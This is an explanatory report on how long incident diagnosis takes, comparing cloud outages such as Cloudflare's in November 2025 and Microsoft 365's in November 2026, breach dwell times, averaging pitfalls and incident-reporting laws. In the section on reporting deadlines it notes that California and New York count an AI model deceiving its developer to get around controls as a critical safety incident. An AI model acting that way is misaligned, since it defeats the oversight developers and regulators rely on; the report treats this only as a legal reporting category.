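# How long diagnosis takes: software outages, security breaches and AI incidents compared

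## What gets timed in an incident, and why deadlines make it matter

People who run computer services use "incident" to mean an event that disrupts a service or exposes its data and needs an immediate response. Examples include a website that stops loading and an outsider getting into a company's systems. Since companies began selling access to AI models, the word has also come to cover problems with those models, such as a model giving much worse answers than it did the week before or acting outside the limits its developer set. In each case, the company has to find out what happened, why, how far it reached and whether it is over. Cloud operators and breach investigators have recorded for years how long this takes, and the law now requires some companies to report a few of the answers by a fixed date.

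### Five moments on one timeline

Most of what anyone times in an incident comes down to five moments:

- F: the fault or the intrusion begins.
- D: a person or a monitoring system detects it.
- M: the harm to users stops.
- C: investigators establish the cause by evidence.
- S: investigators establish the scope, meaning which systems, data and people the incident reached.

The usual measures are differences between them:

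- Time to detect = D − F.
- Dwell time = D − F for a breach, usually in days. It is how long the intruder was present before anyone noticed.
- Time to mitigate = M − F, or M − D where a source starts the clock at detection.
- Time to cause = C − D.

Suppose engineers release a faulty configuration at 10:00 on a Monday. An alarm goes off at 10:10, and at 10:25 they restore the previous version, which ends the errors. On Wednesday at 10:10 they find the defect, and by Friday they have a full count of the customers who saw errors. The time to detect is 10 minutes, the time to mitigate is 25 minutes (15 if the clock starts at detection) and the time to cause is 48 hours from detection. The service runs normally for almost two days before anyone knows what went wrong.

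Rollback, the return of a system to an earlier version, is a common reason for such a gap. Engineers roll back because the old version worked, so the trouble probably came in with the new one. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's site reliability engineers (the people who keep its large services running) learn from failure, describes a case. An engineer pushed a thoroughly tested release, and an unexpected interaction took down a critical service. He immediately rolled the change back, which he could do without understanding the interaction, and the outage lasted four minutes.

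A breach has no such shortcut. Restoring a server to last week's version may shut the intruder out, but it does not retrieve the files the intruder copied, and the restored version may still have the vulnerability the intruder used. Restoring the server may also erase the evidence investigators need to establish C and S.

Anyone who compares published figures has to check where each clock starts. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Martin Check, an engineering manager on Microsoft's Azure cloud, explains that Azure starts timing when customers can first see the impact, even if Microsoft's own monitoring missed it. The time a defect spends in the code before then doesn't count. Azure's time to mitigate is the sum of three stages: time to detect, time to engage, which runs from detection until the right engineer is on the case, and time to fix, which runs until that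 engineer has mitigated the problem. A team that starts its clock at detection leaves out the first stage, which can be long. Azure's time to detect was 10 times higher when customers found the outage than when monitoring caught it.

An incident's start and end times are also partly a matter of judgement. A speaker in a talk that IT Revolution published called incident duration "fuzzy on both ends". The speaker explained that sometimes a machine records these times and sometimes a person decides them, and people do not always correct the record later.

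### The postmortem

Much of what outsiders know about these moments comes from postmortems, which the responsible team writes once service is back. A postmortem records what happened, whom it affected, what responders did, what caused it and what work should prevent a repeat. Postmortems take time to write, so Google's teams decide in advance which incidents need one. The common triggers are user-visible downtime or degradation beyond a set threshold, any data loss, intervention by an on-call engineer (including a rollback), a resolution that takes too long, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem by hand. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem. The four-minute outage qualifies under these rules.

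Senior engineers then review the draft, and Google's engineers consider a postmortem worthless without such a review. The reviewers check whether the team collected the key data, assessed the full impact, analysed the cause deeply enough and gave the fixes the right priority.

They also insist that a postmortem be blameless. Its writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the habit to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The practical argument is that people stop reporting errors if a company shames them for making them. The engineer behind the four-minute outage instead got two bonuses from his peers and a round of applause at a company-wide meeting. Blamelessness matters for timing because D is often the moment when somebody first saw something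 odd, and an engineer who expects punishment has a reason to remember that moment as later than it was.

The phrase "root cause" is harder to defend than the rest of the practice, because it suggests that every failure has a single underlying cause and that the investigation ends when it is found. Google's engineers write of "root cause(s)" and also of "contributing causes". The sample postmortem that Medrano Llama (2022), a Google engineer, reproduces in a set of slides shows why. In this invented case, a search service for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after a new sonnet is discovered. The entry under "Root Causes" is a cascading failure caused by exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak that appeared only when searches failed. The leak would probably have stayed harmless for a while longer without the rush of users, and the servers might have coped with the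 rush if there had been no leak. Calling either one the root cause is therefore a choice, and engineers tend to choose whichever is easiest to fix.

Critics of the phrase therefore prefer to list contributing causes, which is more accurate but makes C harder to date. If a failure needed four conditions, investigators might confirm one within an hour and another after three weeks, and a company can honestly report either as the time to cause. A workable test is whether investigators can name the conditions that mattered and show, from logs or by reproducing the failure, that it would not have happened without them.

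### Medians, means and the cases that go missing

If five outages last 20, 30, 40, 60 and 1,440 minutes (a full day), the median, or middle value, is 40 minutes. The mean, the total divided by five, is 318 minutes, more than five hours. None of the outages lasts close to 318 minutes. If the longest lasted two days instead of one, the mean would rise to 606 minutes and the median would still be 40.

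The median and the mean are both correct, but they suit different purposes. The median is better for an engineer who wants to know how long a typical outage lasts. A customer who loses money during downtime cares more about the total, 91% of which comes from the single day-long outage. Readers can mistake one figure for the other when a company publishes either as "average repair time". Comparing this year's mean with last year's can also mislead, because one bad day can account for the whole difference.

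Real incidents look more like this list than like a bell curve. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post on the mean time to repair, compares two theoretical distributions of incident length. Under a Poisson distribution, most incidents cluster around the mean of 15 minutes, and a 100-minute incident practically never happens. Under a power law, the most common length is one minute, but very long incidents keep occurring. The mean of a sample from the power law therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of those very long incidents.

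People disagree about how much to give up because of this. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report based on simulations, concludes that such means are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. Others go further and tell companies to stop collecting durations altogether. In *measuring incidents*, jabenninghoff argues from experience with cybersecurity data that this is a mistake, and that the useful question is under what conditions a change in duration signals an improvement. Azure's teams took a middle course, reporting percentiles and examining outliers separately where their data were sparse or had large outliers.

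Incident statistics always have cases missing, and no choice of average corrects for that. An intrusion that nobody ever detects has no D, so it appears in no dwell-time figure. An outage that engineers never explain has no C. Suppose a team explains four of its five failures after 1, 2, 3 and 10 days and gives up on the fifth. The mean time to cause for the explained cases is 4 days and the median is 2.5. If the fifth case is included as "longer than all the others", the median rises to 3 days and the mean can't be calculated. The median can still be calculated as long as fewer than half of the cases are unsolved, which is a good reason to prefer it here, but only a team that has counted its unsolved cases can do so properly.

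Many teams do not keep count. At Azure, some services never seemed to get more reliable even though they appeared to be fixing every problem they logged. Check's team found that these services either completed few root-cause analyses or listed too few repairs in them, so the records contained little about the failures. The team decided that every incident that missed its target for detection, engagement or mitigation should have a repair attached, and counted each one without a repair as hidden debt. Security teams have no equivalent way to count intrusions they never noticed.

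### Reporting deadlines in late 2026

Until recently, a company could take as long as it liked over C and S unless its customers or an industry regulator pressed it. Several laws now set deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive covers cyber incidents at organisations in 18 sectors, according to IR-OS's *NIS2 Directive*, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes its three reporting stages. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that depends on what a system does.

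California and New York have written rules for developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. California's SB 53 sets a general reporting deadline and a much shorter one for emergencies, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives both. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, compares the final deadline in New York's RAISE Act with California's. The statute text at Counsel Stack and the article from IRMI show that both states require the same four items in a report.

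| Rule | Deadline | What the report must contain | In force in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act; any likely cross-border impact | Yes, through national laws, which were due by 17 October 2024 |
| NIS2, notification | 72 hours | First assessment of severity and impact; technical signs of the intrusion, where available | Yes, as above |
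| NIS2, final report | One month | Detailed description, root cause, mitigation, cross-border impact | Yes, as above |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No list in the article; the first report may be incomplete if a complete one follows | Formally since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start only in December 2027 |
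| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short, plain statement; whether it involved internal use of a model | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same four items as in California | No, from 1 January 2027 |

The NIS2 reporting stages follow the order in which organisations usually learn the answers. After a day, an organisation has to report little more than detection and a suspicion, and the Luxembourg regulator ILR tells companies that they may send this early warning before they can define the impact. At 72 hours, the organisation gives a first estimate of the scope. Only the final report requires a root cause, according to the stage-by-stage table in the compliance guide *NIS2*. If the incident is still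 going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report and has a month after it finishes handling the incident to complete the final one. The recitals in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* add that member states should ensure that reporting does not take people away from dealing with the incident.

Under Article 73, a different sort of cause triggers the duty to report. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the harm, with an outer limit of 15 days. It is often clear that the system led to the harm long before anyone knows why it behaved as it did. After reporting, the provider must investigate why, and the article sets no end date for that investigation. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation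 of the causes. A developer that retrains a faulty model without telling them first could break this rule.

Article 73 of the AI Act, the duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI, seems to bind nobody until 2 December 2027. The amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 73 with the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The draft guidance and report template that the European Commission published in September 2025 still give August 2026 as the start.

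A frontier model that misbehaves would more likely fall under a separate EU route, the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that never finds the cause of a failure could therefore keep sending updates indefinitely.

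The American laws require less explanation in the report, since a short, plain statement need not include a cause. Diagnosis matters earlier, when the developer decides whether a reportable event has happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes New York Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo as starting the 72 hours when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Both states count among such incidents a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Telling deception from an ordinary error can take substantial investigation, and a slow investigation delays the start of the reporting period. A developer that learns more after filing in New York may submit an amended report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY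 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Little of this information will reach outside researchers soon. California's Office of Emergency Services already accepts reports through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and even legislators may receive them with trade secrets redacted. The office's first summary is due in 2027, and New York's is due in 2028.

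## Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. It passes requests to the sites, filters out attacks and tries to tell people from automated visitors ("bots"). When the network fails, its customers' sites become unreachable even if the sites themselves are working. That happened for about three hours on 18 November 2025, in Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The company published a postmortem the same evening (Krebs on Security, 2025), detailed enough to time almost every step.

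### From a database permission to an error page

The outage began with a change meant to improve security. Cloudflare uses ClickHouse, database software that spreads each table over many machines (Cloudflare, 2025). The pieces on the individual machines belong to a database named "r0", and a combined view of them belongs to one named "default". Users could already read the pieces, but when they asked which columns a table had, they saw only the columns in "default". At 11:05 (all times in this case are UTC), engineers began to make access to "r0" explicit so that each query could run under the account and limits of the user who sent it.

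One program depended on the old behaviour. Every five minutes it queried the database for a table's columns and wrote the result to a "feature file", the list of traits that Cloudflare's bot-detection model uses to score each request. The query named the table but not the database, so after the change it returned the columns in "r0" as well as those in "default", which put duplicates in the file.

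The file then went out to every machine in the network, where the core proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, loads it. To run faster, the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, and it accepts at most 200. Cloudflare normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so there must have been more duplicates than that suggests. The code that checked the limit could not handle a file that was too long, and it crashed. Visitors got an error page with a code in the 500s, which indicates a failure on the server's side.

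### The outage on the clock

| Time (UTC) | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change | None yet: no customer notices anything |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic | F |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem | D |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating by hand, and open an incident call at 11:35 | |
| 13:05 | Two affected services bypass the current proxy, and errors fall | Partial relief |
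| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger | C, provisionally |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out; a test with an old file succeeds | C, confirmed |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services work again | M |
| 17:06 | The last services recover | End of all impact |
| Evening | Cloudflare publishes a list of affected services | S, at the latest |

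The start time is slightly uncertain. The opening paragraph of the postmortem has the failures beginning at 11:20, and the timeline at the end has 11:28. The later time matches the detailed log, and it follows Azure's rule of starting the clock when customers can first see the impact. The intervals are then:

- Time to detect = 11:31 − 11:28 = 3 minutes.
- Time to cause = 13:37 − 11:31 = 2 hours 6 minutes until the engineers were confident, or 14:24 − 11:31 = 2 hours 53 minutes until a test proved them right.
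- Time to mitigate = 14:30 − 11:28 = 3 hours 2 minutes, or 2 hours 59 minutes from detection.
- Time to full recovery = 17:06 − 11:28 = 5 hours 38 minutes.

*Code Orange*, Cloudflare's later resilience plan, gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes. That is exactly an hour less than the time between 11:20 and 14:30, so it may be a mistake.

Neither time for C covers the whole explanation. By 14:24 the engineers had shown that the file caused the crashes, but the timeline does not record when they traced the file back to the permission change and the careless query. They must have done so by the evening, because the postmortem explains both. They did not need to know this to restore service.

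The engineers did have to find the file, though, so C comes before M here. The Google engineer in the four-minute outage knew what to roll back because he had just released it. At Cloudflare, a program made a new feature file every five minutes, and the team had to work out that this file, out of everything running on the network, needed replacing. Recovery then took another 53 minutes. The engineers had to stop the program from sending out more bad files, put an old one into the distribution queue by hand and force the proxy to restart. After 14:30 they were still restarting stuck services, and a backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard between 14:40 and 15:30.

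The scope of the outage was fairly easy to establish, since a failed request leaves an error in the logs. It was harder to establish whether the outage had given anyone access they should not have had. Cloudflare sells a login service, Access, for its customers' internal applications. The company could report that every failed login had ended at an error page, so none of those users had reached the application, and that its logs had recorded the successful logins correctly.

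### Why it took two hours to find the file

The engineers spent 93 of the 126 minutes between detection and the first confident diagnosis working on the wrong service. The first visible symptom was trouble in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, and they tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they made Workers KV and Access bypass the current proxy, and the errors fell. Cloudflare does not describe how the engineers got from there to the feature file, but the bypass probably helped, because the recovery suggested that the fault was in the proxy. They reached the diagnosis 32 minutes after the bypass.

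The failure was intermittent, which made diagnosis harder. Engineers were gradually rolling out the permission change across the database machines, and the query produced a bad feature file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error.

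Intermittent errors also make it unreliable to test a remedy by seeing whether the errors stop. Suppose half of the machines have the change, so each new file has an even chance of being bad. An engineer who tries a useless remedy while the errors are occurring then has an even chance of seeing them stop when the next file arrives, and may well credit the remedy. The confusion ended only when every machine had the change and the network failed continuously, which worsened the outage but made the evidence clearer.

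Some of the team thought Cloudflare was under attack. It had recently faced a series of very large floods of junk traffic from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and its own network kept failing and recovering, much as it might under waves of such traffic. Then Cloudflare's status page, where customers check whether its services are working, went down too, by coincidence. This made an attack seem more likely because the page runs entirely outside Cloudflare's infrastructure. An internal fault should not have affected it, but an attacker could have hit both.

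Suspecting an attack was reasonable on that evidence. It is hard to say how much this delayed the diagnosis, because the company does not record when the team dropped the idea. Cloudflare's debugging systems added another false clue. They automatically attach extra information to errors that the software fails to handle, and there were so many of these errors that the systems used enough computing power to slow down the responses that still got through.

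### Four conditions for a fast diagnosis

Two hours is still quick for a fault that began in a database and appeared as a failure of web traffic around the world. Four conditions made that possible:

1. An explicit error, so that somebody or something notices at once that the system has failed.
2. A recent change to suspect.
3. A known good version to restore.
4. A test that confirms the cause as soon as engineers try it.

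The explicit error mattered most at the start, when the crash produced a large number of server errors and an automated test caught them within three minutes. The crash message was less helpful. It included the part of the program that had stopped and the general kind of error, but not the feature file or the limit of 200.

The outage shows how an explicit error can speed up detection. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one, and both versions received the bad file. The new version crashed. The old one kept running without an explicit error but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. If every customer had still been on the old version, the first sign might have been complaints about blocked visitors, and it is unlikely that anyone would have noticed in three minutes.

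The errors began 23 minutes after a change to database permissions. A change that recent is normally a strong suspect, but the timing helped less than it might have because the symptom was in web traffic. A list of recent changes is useful only to someone who can see how one of them might have affected the part that failed.

Once the engineers suspected the file, they could test the idea by loading an earlier version known to be good. When service recovered at 14:24, they had both confirmed the diagnosis and found the remedy, which reached the whole network six minutes later. The test showed that the file mattered but not why it was wrong, and if the team had stopped there, the program that generated it would have kept producing bad files.

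Cloudflare has since tried to make it possible to restore a known good version without a diagnosis. It reports in its 2026 follow-up to *Code Orange* that most internal configuration changes now reach the network gradually, with monitoring that can reverse them automatically, and that systems fall back where possible on the last working configuration. Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented the November outage and a 25-minute outage on 5 December 2025 that affected 28% of the applications behind its network. Automatic reversal should shorten the time to mitigate, but it could lengthen the time to cause if engineers feel less pressure to explain a failure once the errors stop.

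The outage involved an AI component, but the fault was conventional. The file fed a machine-learning model, and Cloudflare's resilience plan calls the November change an automatic update to its bot classifier. Nobody had to examine the model's training or ask why it scored a given request as it did. Any program that reads a list into a fixed amount of memory can fail in this way, and the remedy was a shorter list. The zero scores from the old proxy also came from a bad input file, and a good file corrected them. Although a register could list the outage under AI because of the component involved, classifying it by its cause, as a configuration error, is a better guide to how long a diagnosis will take.

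### When providers publish an explanation

Cloudflare published unusually quickly. CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon software runs on its customers' computers, released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update made about 8.5 million Windows devices crash and restart repeatedly, by Microsoft's estimate, reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes after the release, but that could not repair machines that were already crashing. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) came out on 24 July, five days after the failure. By that afternoon, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the number in the week before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. CrowdStrike's 12-page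 *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) followed on 6 August, 18 days after the failure.

Large cloud providers tell customers in advance how long an explanation should take. Microsoft's *After an incident* says that for the biggest Azure failures the company generally publishes a preliminary review within 72 hours of mitigation, while it is still investigating, and a final one within 14 days. The preliminary review of a power failure at an Azure data centre in February 2026, in *Azure status history* (2026), repeats the 14-day figure. The deadlines for Microsoft 365, the company's office software, are shorter. After a 27-minute disruption in April 2026, Microsoft promised a preliminary report within two business days and a final one within five, in a notice that the university Missouri S&T reposted as *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026).

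Azure's 72-hour period resembles the second NIS2 deadline, but it starts at mitigation, while the NIS2 period starts when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. After a day-long outage, Azure's period therefore ends a day later. Microsoft's use of the word "generally" also allows it to be late, whereas the NIS2 deadline is legally binding.

These publication dates give only an upper limit on how long diagnosis took. Cloudflare knew about the file hours before it published anything, and a company may hold back an answer while it checks the details or talks to its lawyers. A company that publishes its final report after 14 days may have found the cause on the first afternoon.

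### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The hardest test of the four conditions in 2026 came on 12 November, when Microsoft's Exchange Online email service and many other Microsoft 365 services failed. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the impact lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next.

Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a defect in the Windows configuration of its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on. A fix that the company began installing in July had introduced the defect, which had no noticeable effect for more than three months. Then North American use reached its daily peak while some servers were out of service and the Teams chat service had moved its traffic onto the same gateways. The gateways could have handled all this without the defect, but servers stopped responding,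 and the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which failed as well. In less than two hours more than 80% were unresponsive, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

The failure was easy to notice, but two of the other conditions were missing. First, the software change that caused it was months old and had passed both its gradual rollout and its load tests. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said on social media that the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer ones. Second, engineers had no convenient version to go back to, because the usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that old. They built a new update that returned the code to its earlier state.

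Testing a suspected cause was also harder. Waiting traffic immediately swamped each repaired server when it came back, so even a correct fix could look like a failure. During the outage, Microsoft acknowledged that some of its recovery changes had not worked as expected, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*.

*Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, gives two of the steps. At 19:20 UTC, three hours after the first impact, Microsoft concluded that the problem was the number of missing servers and not a spike in traffic. At 07:20 the next morning, engineers reversed the July change on part of the capacity, so they must have identified the cause within 15 hours of the first impact, compared with about two hours at Cloudflare. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect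 storm* attributes part of the slow recovery to the search for the defect, but the repair was also slow because each server needed two restarts.

Microsoft kept to its reporting schedule. It declared the incident resolved on Saturday 14 November, published a preliminary report on the 15th or 16th (accounts differ) and released the final one on Friday the 20th, the fifth business day.

The 2026 outage widens the range of diagnosis times but doesn't contradict the overall pattern. With two conditions missing and a third weakened, skilled engineers needed several times as long, but they still found a discrete bug within a day.

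The other large outages of the year mostly had causes that were easier to identify. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists the March failures at Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which followed drone strikes and needed extensive repairs but no diagnosis. A cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London in October and disrupted services for about six hours. The Azure disruption in California in July lasted five hours. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reported that the cause was the accidental removal of network routes.

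Cloudflare had another outage in February 2026, when a cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of its customers' internet addresses. Fixing it took six hours. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company cited by Haranas, found that the outage was especially hard to diagnose from outside because customers who lost their connections might not have realised that Cloudflare was involved.

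## How long cloud outages last in Microsoft's and Google's studies

The Cloudflare and Microsoft 365 outages became well known because they were unusually large. Most serious incidents are smaller, and few people outside the company hear of them. Researchers at Microsoft have studied hundreds of internal postmortems of such incidents, and a Google engineer has tested what can be learned from an average duration.

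### What caused 152 failures of Microsoft Teams

In *How to Fight Production Incidents* (2022), Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues at Microsoft studied 152 high-severity incidents in Teams, the company's chat and meeting service. They included only incidents with a complete postmortem. In a 2023 talk with the same title, Satarin says that one of these incidents had the top severity rating, about 30% had the second and about 70% the third.

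The researchers dropped about 35% of their initial incidents, roughly 80, because the postmortem was incomplete. Some teams may have been too busy to finish it, and others may never have found the cause. The study therefore describes incidents that engineers managed to explain, and it cannot show how often they fail to find a cause.

Code bugs were the most common cause, at 27% of the 152 incidents. The other causes were failures of another service that Teams depended on (16.4%), infrastructure problems (15.8%), deployment errors (13.2%), configuration bugs (12.5%), database or network faults (10.5%) and authentication failures (4.6%). About 60% of the incidents had a cause outside code and configuration.

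Wang, Bansal and colleagues report in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Microsoft's own summary of the work, that incidents caused by code bugs or dependency failures took significantly longer on average to detect and to mitigate than those with other causes.

Much of the delay occurs because a monitor raises an alarm only when a measurement crosses a limit that an engineer chose beforehand. This works well for a machine that loses power, but a new bug can break something that nobody thought to measure. Thirteen of the Teams incidents had no monitor, and code bugs caused 70% of those.

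In a dependency failure, a fault in one team's service causes symptoms in another team's. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents* (2019), a summary of an earlier study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a service that used to return a success code and an empty list when a search found nothing. After a change, it returned a "not found" error, which broke the programs that relied on it. The service would still have looked healthy to the team that made the change. Satarin reports that dependency failures made up 42% of the Teams incidents that monitoring could not have detected at the time, or three of only seven.

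A larger Microsoft study, *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023), supports the explanation. Across 306 services in 2022, monitors caught 96.7% of incidents, but that total includes minor alarms that nobody investigated. The researchers also classified 579 repairs that teams had made to their monitoring after incidents with a postmortem. In more than 40% of cases no relevant monitor had existed, and in another 30% the monitor had faulty logic or lacked the data it needed. Of the incidents that monitors had missed, 27% led to an outage or affected customers.

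### Stopping the harm without a repair

Satarin also lists how the Teams engineers ended each incident. The last column of the table is an inference from the type of action.

| How the incident ended | Share of the 152 | What engineers had to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | Which recent change to suspect |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding capacity or moving traffic | 21.1% | Which part was failing |
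| Fix from outside the team | 15.8% | Whose service was at fault |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% | Which setting to change |
| One-off workaround | 11.8% | Depends on the workaround |
| Code fix | 7.9% | Where the defect was |
| The problem went away | 7.9% | Nothing |

Engineers fixed code or configuration in 21.1% of the incidents, so they ended nearly 80% without doing either. Microsoft's summary applies the 80% only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs. Satarin applies it to all 152 incidents, and his arithmetic matches the shares in the table, so he is probably right. Engineers made only 32 code or configuration fixes, so they ended at least 28 of the 60 incidents caused by such bugs, nearly half, by some other means.

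Engineers mitigated 47% of configuration bugs by rolling back and only 21% by correcting the configuration. Rolling back was also faster, since incidents that needed a manual fix to code or configuration took significantly longer to mitigate.

Engineers therefore mitigate most incidents without first repairing the cause, though they may still need part of a diagnosis, as they did at Cloudflare. Poor documentation, weak procedures and manual deployment steps delayed mitigation in 30% of the Teams incidents even after the team had identified the cause. The complexity of the cause delayed it in only 7%. That figure may be too low, because in 28% of the incidents the researchers could not tell what, if anything, had delayed mitigation.

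### What one long incident does to an average

The Teams averages are based on only 41 code bugs and 25 dependency failures, so a single very long incident could change either average considerably.

Bunschoten (2025), in *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, collected 979 incident reports that Google had published about its services. Only 258 mentioned a "root cause", and 56 of those were too vague to classify, which leaves a usable cause in about one report in five. He classified 50 reports by hand and had a language model sort the rest. The mean time to repair was 54 hours for code defects and 69.8 hours for incompatible software versions, compared with 13 to 20 hours for other causes.

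He also divided the incidents by whether the text suggested a recent change or a fault that had been there for some time. The second group had a mean time to repair of 24.5 hours, which fell to 11.7 hours when he removed one incident of 1,063 hours, or 44 days. For the mean to fall that far, the group must have contained about 80 incidents, and the longest must have accounted for more than half of their combined hours. He found 53 code defects, and one incident of that length would add 20 hours to the mean of a group that size. The 54-hour figure is therefore weak evidence that code defects at Google take four times as long as other faults.

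Removing the outlier doesn't solve the problem, though. In a June 2026 post on Marc's Blog, the engineer Marc Brooker objects to trimmed averages because the longest recoveries dominate what customers experience. A program can hide one slow response by giving up and trying again, but this doesn't work for a slow recovery.

### Davidovič's simulation

Štěpán Davidovič's report for Google is the best-known argument against using average durations to judge a team. He took incident durations from three companies, which he called A, B and C. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, reproduces their totals for 2019: 173, 103 and 609 incidents. The test takes four steps:

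1. Split a company's incidents into two halves at random.
2. Shorten every incident in one half by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that always works.
3. Compare the mean durations of the two halves, as a manager would compare last year with this year.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and count how often the mean shows the improvement.

Every incident in the second half gets shorter, so a reliable measure would improve every time, but the mean often got worse. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, ran the same experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and says the mean came out longer about a third of the time.

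A short calculation explains why. At Company B the median incident lasted 67 minutes and the 95th percentile, the length that only 5% of incidents exceeded, was 528 minutes. Suppose that the durations are lognormal, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Then:

- Spread of the logarithms: σ = ln(528 ÷ 67) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.25, where 1.645 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile.
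- Standard deviation of the durations: √(e^σ² − 1) ≈ 1.95 times the mean.
- Random error in the mean of 51 incidents, half of Company B's total for 2019: 1.95 ÷ √51 ≈ 27% of the mean.
- Random error in the difference between the two halves: √(27² + 24²) ≈ 36% of the mean.

The real improvement is 10% and the noise is 36%, so the improved half looks worse in about 39% of the splits. Chance can also make the improvement look far larger than it is, which is just as misleading for a company deciding whether to renew a contract.

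Davidovič also ran the comparison without shortening any incidents, and many runs still showed a much better or much worse average. Surfing Complexity repeats the exercise with invented data, drawing 25 incidents a month from the same distribution, which has a mean of 15 minutes. Over the first 12 months, the monthly average starts low, jumps in the third month, falls until the eighth and rises sharply in the twelfth. These changes are all noise, but a manager could easily find a story to explain each one.

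According to jabenninghoff's summary of Davidovič's results in *Measuring Incident Duration*, the median and the 95th percentile did not work well either. The geometric mean worked, but only with 500 or more incidents. It is the average of the logarithms, converted back into minutes, so one huge value raises it much less than it raises an ordinary average. Davidovič allowed two exceptions, saying that durations are informative when there is a great deal of data, as with the storage company Backblaze's hard disk failure statistics, or when the change is very large, such as an 80% reduction.

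He also noted that durations don't reflect the number of incidents, a problem that larger samples do not solve. Suppose a team has ten outages of 10 minutes and one of 200, for a mean of 27 minutes. If it then prevents all the short ones, its total downtime falls by a third, but its mean rises to 200 minutes.

### The VOID and its critics

Courtney Nash, who repeated the simulation, created the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, which collects public reports of software failures. It held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations in March 2022, and almost 10,000 from 613 organisations when she gave a talk later that year. Since the number of organisations hardly changed, a few companies must have supplied most of the new reports. Many of the entries are short notices from status pages, so the database contains only what companies chose to tell the public.

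Nash wants companies to stop using the mean time to repair. Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* explains that the measure came from manufacturing, where it described how long workers took to repair a broken part. Parts of the same type wear out in similar ways, but software engineers tend to fix a known fault and then meet a different one, so last year's repairs may have little in common with this year's.

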